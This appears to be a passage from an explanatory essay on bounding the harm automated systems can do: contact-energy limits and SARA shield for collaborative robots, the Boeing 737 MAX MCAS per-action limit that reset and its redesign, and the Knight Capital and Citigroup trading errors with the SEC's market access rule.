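To measure how much safety rules reduce the robot's usefulness, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table while the robot stood still, in 30 trials of three minutes each. The tasks were stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. They then combined these recordings with a simulation of the arm moving back and forth between two places on the table under different safety rules. They measured how far the arm got along its path, as a percentage of the distance an unrestricted arm would have covered. The figures below are averages for a blunt tool.

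| Safety rule | Progress (%) | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8 | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment before contact | 59.2 | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5 | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3 | Yes |
| Limit contact energy, assuming the person stands still | 83.4 | No |
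| SARA shield | 92.6 | Yes |

The first rule does so badly because the tasks kept people close to the robot almost all the time. The fixed limit of 0.25 m/s loses more than 60% of the work and still isn't provably safe, because even a light arm can cause injury at that speed if it holds something sharp. Stopping at the last safe moment works well until somebody is in the way, and then the arm has to wait for them to leave. The shield lets the arm continue slowly in such situations. Results for the stopping rule also varied more between trials, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the shield.

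Separating trapped from free contact appears to give a gain of about ten points. This is puzzling for a blunt tool, because the paper lists the same energy limits for both kinds of contact, so the distinction should make no difference. The gain is easier to believe for sharp tools, where the limits differ greatly.

People in recordings cannot react to a robot, so the researchers also ran the real arm while a person did the tasks beside it. The shielded arm made 93.7% as much progress as a simulated unrestricted arm, and the arm that stopped at the last safe moment made 55.9% as much. Both figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that people's reactions to the moving arm had little effect on its progress.

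The researchers tested the contact limits on instruments instead of people. For contact that traps part of the body, the arm struck a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. It struck five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 blows exceeded the force limit. The shield limits only the initial blow, so a separate force sensor on the arm triggered a reaction within a tenth of a second to limit the squeeze that follows.

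To test free contact, the researchers had the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy of each blow from the height of the swing. The energy stayed below the shield's limit every time. At higher speeds it was far below, possibly because the collisions were less elastic than the researchers had assumed. A low swing shows that little energy reached the pendulum, but the arm may have been carrying more. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the blows were mild than that the shield calculated the arm's energy correctly.

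In both tests, the researchers gave the shield the position of the imaginary body part. They tested whether the arm obeys the energy limit when the shield has the right position, and did not measure how often the shield would have the wrong one.

### What the guarantee depends on instead

A weak motor limits the force of a blow even if nothing detects the person, but the shield needs the person's position, within a stated error and delay. It also needs a map of everything the arm could trap someone against, and an arm that follows its commands closely. So the guarantee no longer depends on the planner, but it depends on sensors and on assumptions about people.

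One of those assumptions, the top speed of 1.6 m/s, is a convention from a safety standard rather than a physical limit. Thumm and Althoff cited the same standard in 2022 but assumed 2 m/s. At that speed, a hand could travel 60 centimetres during a 0.3-second stop instead of 48. Someone who trips and throws out an arm might exceed both speeds, and could then reach a place where the shield had ruled out contact, while the robot was still moving fast.

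The researchers also assume that people don't actively move into a painful collision, because the energy check includes only the robot's motion. A hand with the standard's mass of 0.6 kg carries 0.77 J at 1.6 m/s, which exceeds the 0.49 J limit even if the robot arm is still, so no limit on the robot can prevent such a collision.

A sensor failure that the system detects is fairly harmless, because the arm can carry out the stop that has already passed the check. An undetected error is much worse. The experiments used a motion-tracking system to measure the person's position. If such a system places a hand half a metre from its true position, the shield will approve movements that are safe only for the measured position, and the worst case is a collision at the arm's full speed. In the pendulum test the Schunk arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, so at 1 m/s it would have 2.1 J of kinetic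 energy, more than four times the limit for a hand.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, list ways such active protection can fail, including losing sight of the person, mispredicting their movement and reacting too late. They recommend smooth, light and yielding robot bodies, which make a collision less severe even when active protection fails. A company could also keep a fixed speed cap as a backup to the shield. If the cap only had to prevent lasting injury, while the shield prevented pain, the cap could be higher than the usual contact limits and slow the robot less.

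Tracking motion with markers on the body is also awkward in a factory. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the markers with a pair of cameras and neural networks that estimate the person's pose and predict their next movements. The system surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. When a monitor flags an unfamiliar input, the system falls back on its earlier predictions. This fallback reduced interruptions by 24%, but the robot may keep working for a while using those earlier predictions.

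The researchers put the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for the reliability level that collaborative robots usually need, although meeting this figure is not enough for certification. At that upper limit, one robot would have about one dangerous failure in a million hours, and 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year would have about 19 a year between them.

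The figure also assumes that people behave as they did in the test data, in which a person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, a worker who stays beside the robot all hour faces about 26 times the risk, well outside the required range. The study tested only the strict version of the shield, which allows no contact with a moving arm, and assumed that exactly one person was present throughout.

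### Energy limits around learned controllers

Other groups have applied simpler energy limits to learned controllers. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm, where some contact is hard to avoid. A separate program caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 J. If the learned controller commands a speed that would exceed this cap, the program reduces the speed without changing the direction. In 360 handovers with twelve people, the force on the palm stayed below 10 N.

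The cap is probably only part of the reason the forces were so low. The researchers argue that it keeps the force below 50 N, but under the standard's spring model, a blow of 0.30 J would produce about 210 N on a trapped hand and about 130 N on a hand that is free to recoil. The calculation also uses a mass of 0.93 kg, roughly the weight of the gripper alone. If the arm behind it raised the effective mass to 3 kg, a blow at the permitted speed of 0.8 m/s would carry almost 1 J. Much of the reason for the low forces must therefore be the learned controller's gentle approach, which the researchers had rewarded in training. The safety measures also made the robot less accurate. In a separate test, only half of its reaches ended within a centimetre of the target, which the researchers attribute partly to the cap and partly to differences between the simulation and the real robot.

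*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) also scales down a learned controller's commands, using a power limit and an "energy tank", an energy budget that the controller draws on. The power limit is a rate limit, and the tank makes the method closer to a cumulative limit than a cap on each blow would be.

Zanella and colleagues ask whether limiting energy is enough to ensure safety. The shield's limits suggest that a single energy limit is not enough, since they allow a blunt tool to hit a trapped hand with almost 25 times as much energy as a sharp edge.

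*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a broadly similar system on a working production line at a factory in Pohang, South Korea. A two-armed robot built by the researchers' company, Neuromeka, inserts cables into electric motors and solders them. It made 108 motors in a little over five hours without a fence, and 322 of its 324 cable connections succeeded. Neural networks guide the delicate movements, and another network uses a laser scanner to detect people and objects nearby. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when something enters an outer zone and stops if it enters the inner one.

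After the run, the team calculated that the arms' kinetic energy in the outer zone had peaked at 0.295 J, well below SARA shield's limit of 0.49 J for the hand. However, the system did not enforce that limit during the run, and nobody measured the energy in a collision. The figure also assumes that the robot has slowed down. At full speed, the arms would carry about 0.60 J in the same movement, which is over the limit, so a worker's protection depends on the network detecting them. The network was trained to detect people using moving boxes in a simulation, and its only training data from the real factory contained no people. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

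The comparison with the hand limit also leaves out some of the worst contacts. The peak kinetic energy was 2.7 times the limit for the face. The team considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker bending down to pick up a cable could easily bring their face to that height. Slowing to 43% of normal speed instead of 70% would meet the face limit. The 0.49 J limit also assumes a blunt tool, but one of the arms holds a soldering iron. Both arms exceeded all of SARA shield's limits for a sharp tool hitting a trapped hand, and limiting kinetic energy doesn't prevent burns from the iron.

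The monitor interrupts the work less than a conventional rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 0.2 metres of the table. The team replayed recordings from the production of ten motors and estimated that the monitor lengthened production by 9%, while the conventional rule would have lengthened it by 23%.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which will soon apply to machines like these, requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within its defined task and movement space. A fixed check between a learned planner and the motors is a natural way to meet this requirement, because the check does not have to change when the planner does. Contact limits are still necessary within that space, because a robot can break a person's finger without leaving it.

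The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function itself, and requires an outside body to assess any safety component whose behaviour is self-evolving. It is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold, as a monitor like Neuromeka's might. The same question applies to the camera version of SARA shield, which uses trained networks to find the person.

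## The Boeing 737 MAX and a limit that reset after each use

A controller can stop a robot arm that comes too close to a person, but an airliner cannot stop in the air, so a limit on its automatic systems has to leave the pilots able to fly it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software of a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) limited how far it could push the nose down each time it acted, but not the total. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

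### What MCAS was for

The tail of a 737 carries a small horizontal wing called the *horizontal stabiliser*. A motor slowly tilts the whole surface to balance the aircraft. Hinged panels along its rear edge, called *elevators*, quickly raise or lower the nose when a pilot pulls or pushes the control column. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser with thumb switches until the aircraft holds its path without force on the column. If the stabiliser is badly out of trim, pilots have to counter it with the elevators, which have a limited range of movement.

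The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A vane on each side of the plane's nose measures the angle by turning with the airflow.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), from the US aviation regulator, explains that these engines made the control column feel too light near a stall and in hard turns. Regulations require the force needed to pull the column back to increase as the angle of attack rises, which discourages pilots from pulling into a stall. MCAS made the column heavier by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight, with the wing flaps retracted, and at angles of attack that normal flights never reach.

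### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly when it approached a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to change the feel of the column by the same amount.

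The 2.5-degree limit applied to each action separately. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree command took just over nine seconds, compared with about two seconds for 0.6 degrees.

Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It also used at least two sensors, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

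On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also gave some protection, because it triggered switches at the column's base that blocked automatic nose-down trim. But MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection during each MCAS command, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency. On the blog Satcom Guru, an engineer argues that this change alone should have led Boeing to treat a false MCAS activation as more dangerous.

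### How the commands added up

A single faulty vane could start the following cycle:

1. The vane reports a high angle of attack although the aircraft is flying normally. MCAS uses only one vane on each flight, so it has nothing to compare the reading with.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. The pilot presses the thumb switch to trim the nose back up, which overrides MCAS.
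4. The pilot releases the switch, and MCAS resets.
5. Five seconds later, if the reading is still high, MCAS issues a new command of up to 2.5 degrees, starting from wherever the stabiliser now is.

KNKT traces the reset to an assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral. If they did, every cycle would start from the same place and the error would never exceed 2.5 degrees. But if a pilot reverses only *c* degrees of each full 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser is *n*(2.5 − *c*) degrees out of trim after *n* cycles. If the pilot reverses 2 degrees each time, it is 2.5 degrees out after five cycles, and if the pilot reverses only 1 degree, it is 3 degrees out after two.

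The pilot's own correction also triggered the reset. A brief tap on the thumb switch allowed another full command, while a pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one. A pilot who only tapped the switch after each command could therefore face up to 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement about every 15 seconds.

Only the stabiliser's mechanical range still limited its total movement, and that range was far too wide to help. The stabiliser can tilt 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, so two full commands would take it to the stop. The FAA found that repeated commands put the stabiliser so far out of trim that the crews could not compensate with the elevators alone.

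### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left vane, miscalibrated by a repair shop, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes what followed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted them, MCAS issued more than 20 commands in six minutes. Twenty full commands would add up to 50 degrees, about three times the stabiliser's range. The crew countered each command, but only partly countered the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

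A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several commands, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. He reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. Nine days after the crash, it ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The order was a temporary measure, and safety depended on the pilots' response until Boeing changed the software.

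On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left vane began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully reversed the second command, but the error from the first remained. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, as the procedure required. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches while the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. A manual trim wheel was still available, but Satcom Guru suggests that the forces on the stabiliser made the wheel very hard to turn.

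About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive. All 157 people aboard died. MCAS had moved the stabiliser only three times, compared with more than 20 on the Lion Air flight. The danger depended more on how much of each command the pilots left uncorrected than on the number of commands.

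### The assumption that pilots would respond in time

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". At that rating, the system did not need a second sensor. The NTSB found that Boeing had based the rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls and retrim immediately. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

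These assumptions also made the per-action limit look sufficient. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and other countries' regulators, found that Boeing had considered repeated false activations. According to the panel, as quoted by Satcom Guru, Boeing concluded that several were no worse than one because the crew would retrim after each. The bound on their total effect therefore depended on the pilots' judgment and speed.

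How quickly pilots reacted also mattered more after the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had expected crews to deal with a malfunction within three seconds, even though the crews did not know MCAS existed. In three seconds MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 0.8 degrees, and in ten seconds it can complete a full 2.5-degree command. Under the original limit, one command could have moved the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacted.

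Boeing had evidence that some pilots would respond slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn, and found the result "catastrophic". The planned limit at the time was still 0.6 degrees, but the simulated runaway may have moved the stabiliser further. Boeing cited the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but, according to the House committee, never told the FAA.

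In June 2016 another test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft against repeated MCAS commands. One engineer wrote that a pilot fighting the system could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not otherwise consider it a safety issue. Participants in a meeting that month also discussed false sensor readings and decided against a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

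The simulator tests made the pilots' task look easier than it was. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger the movement. On the real flights, that failure also made the captain's column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to decide which problem to deal with first. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

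It is less clear how thoroughly Boeing tested the higher limit. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change, and Boeing kept the same rating. But AirlineRatings, a trade publication, reports that the Indonesian investigators found no simulator test of the full 2.5 degrees or of repeated false activations.

Boeing did rate a false activation outside the normal range of flight as hazardous, which meant it could happen at most once in ten million flight hours. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in those conditions. Satcom Guru calculated that this assumption let MCAS meet the target even if it malfunctioned once in 10,000 hours. The review panel said this was not a standard way to show compliance.

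The panel also found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. It criticised Boeing for going against its own instructions by relying mainly on the pilots before trying to remove the hazard through design. ISO 12100, the machine-safety standard, also puts design first.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and approved a redesign in November 2020. One change improves how the system determines when to act. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that made the redesign mandatory, requires the software to compare both vanes. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. In both crashes the difference was far larger, so this check would have disabled MCAS.

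When the comparison fails to catch an error, it does not limit what MCAS can do. Both vanes could fail in the same way, although the FAA considers this very unlikely. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one vane, MCAS keeps operating on the other alone. A bird could then bend the remaining vane and trigger a false command.

Two other changes limit the effect of a false command. First, MCAS can now act only once for each episode of high angle of attack. If the pilot uses the thumb switches, MCAS pauses but does not reset, and its nose-down commands cannot add up to more than 2.5 degrees during the episode. MCAS can start again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. Boeing did not reduce the maximum size of a command, but the limit now applies to the whole episode rather than to each action.

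That limit still resets with each new episode, so a faulty reading that kept rising and falling could set off a series of commands. The software filters the readings to reduce this risk, and the second change limits the total stabiliser movement if the filter fails. The software records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acts, and if the stabiliser later moves too far from that position, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. The FAA requires this limit to leave the elevators enough movement for the crew to hold level flight with the column, without trimming or using the cutout switches.

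Even this limit does not cover a whole flight. The software can record a new starting position after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. But a crew flying by hand now has at least five minutes, instead of five seconds, to restore the trim before the limit resets.

The new limits are part of the same flight software as MCAS, so a computer fault could defeat both. During the review, Boeing and the FAA identified an extremely unlikely computer failure that would still have required quick action from the pilots. Boeing therefore made each of the two flight computers check the other's trim commands and block them after a total of one second of disagreement. At MCAS's speed, the stabiliser moves about a quarter of a degree in that time.

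In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel judged the redesign safe once Boeing and the FAA had completed eleven tasks, one of which was to deal with computer failures of this kind. Pilots also received new training and revised checklists, but the FAA no longer accepts a design in which safety depends on how quickly they complete an emergency procedure.

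### What the tighter limit cost

The new limits barely restrict MCAS while the sensors work. It acts at the same angles as before, can still move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and is available again for the next episode. The main drawback is that when the vanes disagree, the aircraft loses MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with an older function that adjusts the stabiliser to help hold a steady speed. The airline must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again.

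Without MCAS, the column does not get as heavy near a stall as the rules require. The FAA still allows the flight to continue, because its rules are less strict after a failure than when everything works. The agency compares this to losing one of two engines, after which an airliner must still be able to fly and land safely. Boeing and the FAA tested stalls with and without MCAS and found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules in both cases. Without MCAS, a pilot can still reduce the angle of attack by pushing the column forward. The FAA also tested a single false activation of MCAS and found that pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone.

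The British pilots' union and relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian flight were among those who wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. With three, the software could ignore a faulty reading and keep MCAS running. The FAA decided this was unnecessary because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. That reasoning would not apply to a system the aircraft needs at all times, which the FAA requires to keep working after any single failure. Designers could not make such a system safe simply by having it shut off when two sensors disagree.

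## Knight Capital and the rule on automated trading

A trading program can repeat an action more than a thousand times a second, far faster than MCAS, which could repeat a limited movement about every 15 seconds. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, but Knight took 45 minutes to stop the software and lost more than $460 million. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic limits that could have prevented most of this loss, but Knight had not complied with it.

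### How 212 orders became four million trades

Brokers use a program called an order router to split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to different exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the accident to Power Peg, an old function in Knight's router. Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer and stopped trading once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code, which disabled this cumulative limit, and did not test Power Peg again.

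In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order.

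By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (*long* positions) and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others (*short* positions). A short position loses money when the price rises, because the seller has to buy the shares later. Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

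The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Eleven months after the accident, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, and the business continued as part of the combined company.

### Limits and warnings that blocked nothing

Knight did have a limit that would have been low enough. The unwanted shares went into the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position (its long and short positions added together). The gross position reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If it grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. But nothing connected the limit to the router, so the router kept sending orders.

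Knight's main tool for monitoring risk displayed positions only after trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It did not send alerts or show Knight's risk limits, so whoever was watching had to remember the limits. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

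The SEC order suggests why Knight had left this gap. Most of Knight's checks came before an order reached the router, so they could catch a customer's mistake but not the router's own. When Knight reviewed its controls for the new rule in 2011, staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether the firm could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one that halted certain strategies when they lost too much money.

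Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff, starting at about 8:01. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by including them in its monitoring.

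While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### What the rule requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. One aim was to end "naked" access, in which a broker's customers sent orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without passing any of the broker's checks. By one estimate, this accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or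 capital threshold. These checks must run automatically before an order reaches the market.

Checking the price and size of each order would probably have done little at first on 1 August, since the individual trades were unremarkable. Knight already had a price check, which stopped the router from trading more than 9.5% away from the market price when the customer's order arrived. However, the check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this kind. If it had covered them, the router would eventually have had to stop trading some of the stocks whose prices moved furthest.

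The rule also requires brokers to block orders that appear to be duplicates. At Knight, the most useful check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, any further order is an error. This check would have stopped the excess trading almost at once, whatever fault had caused the router to trade too much.

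A capital threshold for the whole firm would have worked even if nobody had anticipated this kind of fault. Knight's gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a threshold of $100 million would have blocked further orders after about 40 seconds. A threshold on the *net* position, in which long and short positions cancel out, would have been much less effective because Knight's net position reached only about $350 million.

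The broker also has to count orders toward the threshold when it sends them, because a fast program can send far too many before the first trades are reported back. The position limits for Knight's trading groups didn't include orders still waiting for a buyer or seller.

The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its checks. That requirement would have changed nothing that morning, because Knight already controlled its own router. It matters when customers trade through a broker, because a customer who controlled the checks would be doing what the SEC called "policing itself". A customer may add stricter limits but cannot loosen the broker's.

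A law that requires a limit does not ensure that a firm has an adequate one. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate required under the rule, believing that the firm's controls complied. By mistake, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC later found that the controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011.

### The value of a rate limit

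Suppose one action can do harm of at most *h*, the agent can act at most *r* times a second, and somebody stops it within *T* seconds. It can then act at most *rT* times, so

total harm ≤ *h* × *r* × *T*.

In 2010, the SEC used the same reasoning to justify its rule. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders. At 300 shares an order and $20 a share, those orders are worth $720 million.

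Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute, or roughly $110 a trade. The table shows how its total loss would have changed, assuming the same average loss per trade. The last row instead assumes that Knight lost the same share of its gross position, about 7%.

| Limit | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| None (1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes) | $450 million |
| 150 trades a second for 45 minutes | $45 million |
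| 1,500 trades a second, stopped after 5 minutes | $50 million |
| 150 trades a second, stopped after 5 minutes | $5 million |
| Gross position of at most $2 million | $0.14 million |

A rate limit mainly gives people more time to respond. At 150 trades a second, Knight would have needed seven and a half hours to lose $450 million, which is longer than the US trading day. But the formula bounds the total only if something also guarantees a limit on *T*, and at Knight *T* depended on confused people working under pressure. A rate limit must also cover the whole system. If Knight had limited each server separately, removing the new code from the other seven could have raised the total rate up to eightfold.

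These figures are estimates rather than guarantees, because *h* should be the most that one trade could lose, and $110 is an average. The average trade was worth around $1,700, and Knight could have lost all of that if it had bought the shares. If it had sold them short, the possible loss had no upper limit, because the price could keep rising.

A position limit bounds a firm's exposure, but its loss also depends on how far prices move. When Knight stopped the router, it still held the unwanted positions, and its final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. A $2 million position loses $140,000 if prices move against it by 7% and $600,000 if they move by 30%. (A cap on an AI agent's spending is simpler, since the most that can be lost is the amount spent.) To turn a position limit into a limit on loss, a firm has to assume how far prices could move before it can close the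 position.

Even so, the position limit is far better than the rate limit and would probably interfere less with normal business. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a cap of 150 trades a second might have delayed real customers' orders on a busy day. A limit on unmatched trades would restrict trading mainly when something had gone wrong. Knight might have needed a separate account for those trades, though, because the 33 Account also held other positions.

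### What the checks cost

The SEC estimated that the 1,375 brokers covered by the rule would together spend about $114 million to set up their controls and $113 million a year to maintain them. The annual figure is about a quarter of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. Several firms thought the estimates were much too low. The SEC expected maintaining the technology to cost about $47,000 a year per broker, while some firms expected $1 million or more. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the necessary controls.

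Checking every order also takes time, and the SEC accepted that the delay might reduce trading and make it harder to find a buyer or seller. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, a study of the market after the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011, found that the checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but that trading became cheaper for other investors. Dealers who offer to buy and sell shares lose money when faster traders accept an outdated price before the dealers can change it. The delay gave dealers more time to update their prices, and competition made them pass the savings on. This benefit depends on traders competing on speed, so there is little reason to expect it from slowing down a robot or a software agent.

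The checks can also block legitimate orders. Brokers told the SEC that it was hard to distinguish accidental duplicate orders from intentional ones. The SEC let them take each customer's trading history into account. Splitting a credit limit across exchanges can also leave some of it unusable. A broker that allows a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but a customer who uses only one exchange then cannot use the other $800,000.

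Counting every order as a future trade also overstates the risk, because some strategies cancel most of their orders. The SEC therefore allowed brokers to discount orders that are unlikely to lead to trades, using a statistical model that they must keep checking. This blocks fewer legitimate orders, but if a faulty program's orders are much more likely to lead to trades than the model predicts, the program's real exposure can exceed the threshold.

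### Blocks that people can override

Ten years after Knight, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The British financial regulator's *Final Notice* (FCA, 2024) describes how this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The case fell under British rules, but it shows how different kinds of checks perform.

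The trader's screen displayed 711 warnings in a single window, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which the trader could override, and a single click overrode all of them. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 were *hard blocks*, which the trader could not override. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders.

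The other $196 billion got through because the hard blocks applied to each order separately and allowed up to $2 billion per order. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the London desk did not. The FCA found that this limit would have prevented the incident. London had a soft block on basket value, but the trader could override it, and it could not calculate the value that morning because market data was missing.

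The trading program was designed to spread the sales over the day, which worked like a rate limit. Other automatic checks suspended $163 billion of the orders, apparently mostly because the program was sending messages too quickly. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the orders that had reached the program, and it lost $48 million. The monitoring team that received the alerts never raised the alarm, and a second team raised it by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

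Citigroup then added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. The limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is almost 70 times the size of the order the trader meant to place, and it applies to each basket separately.

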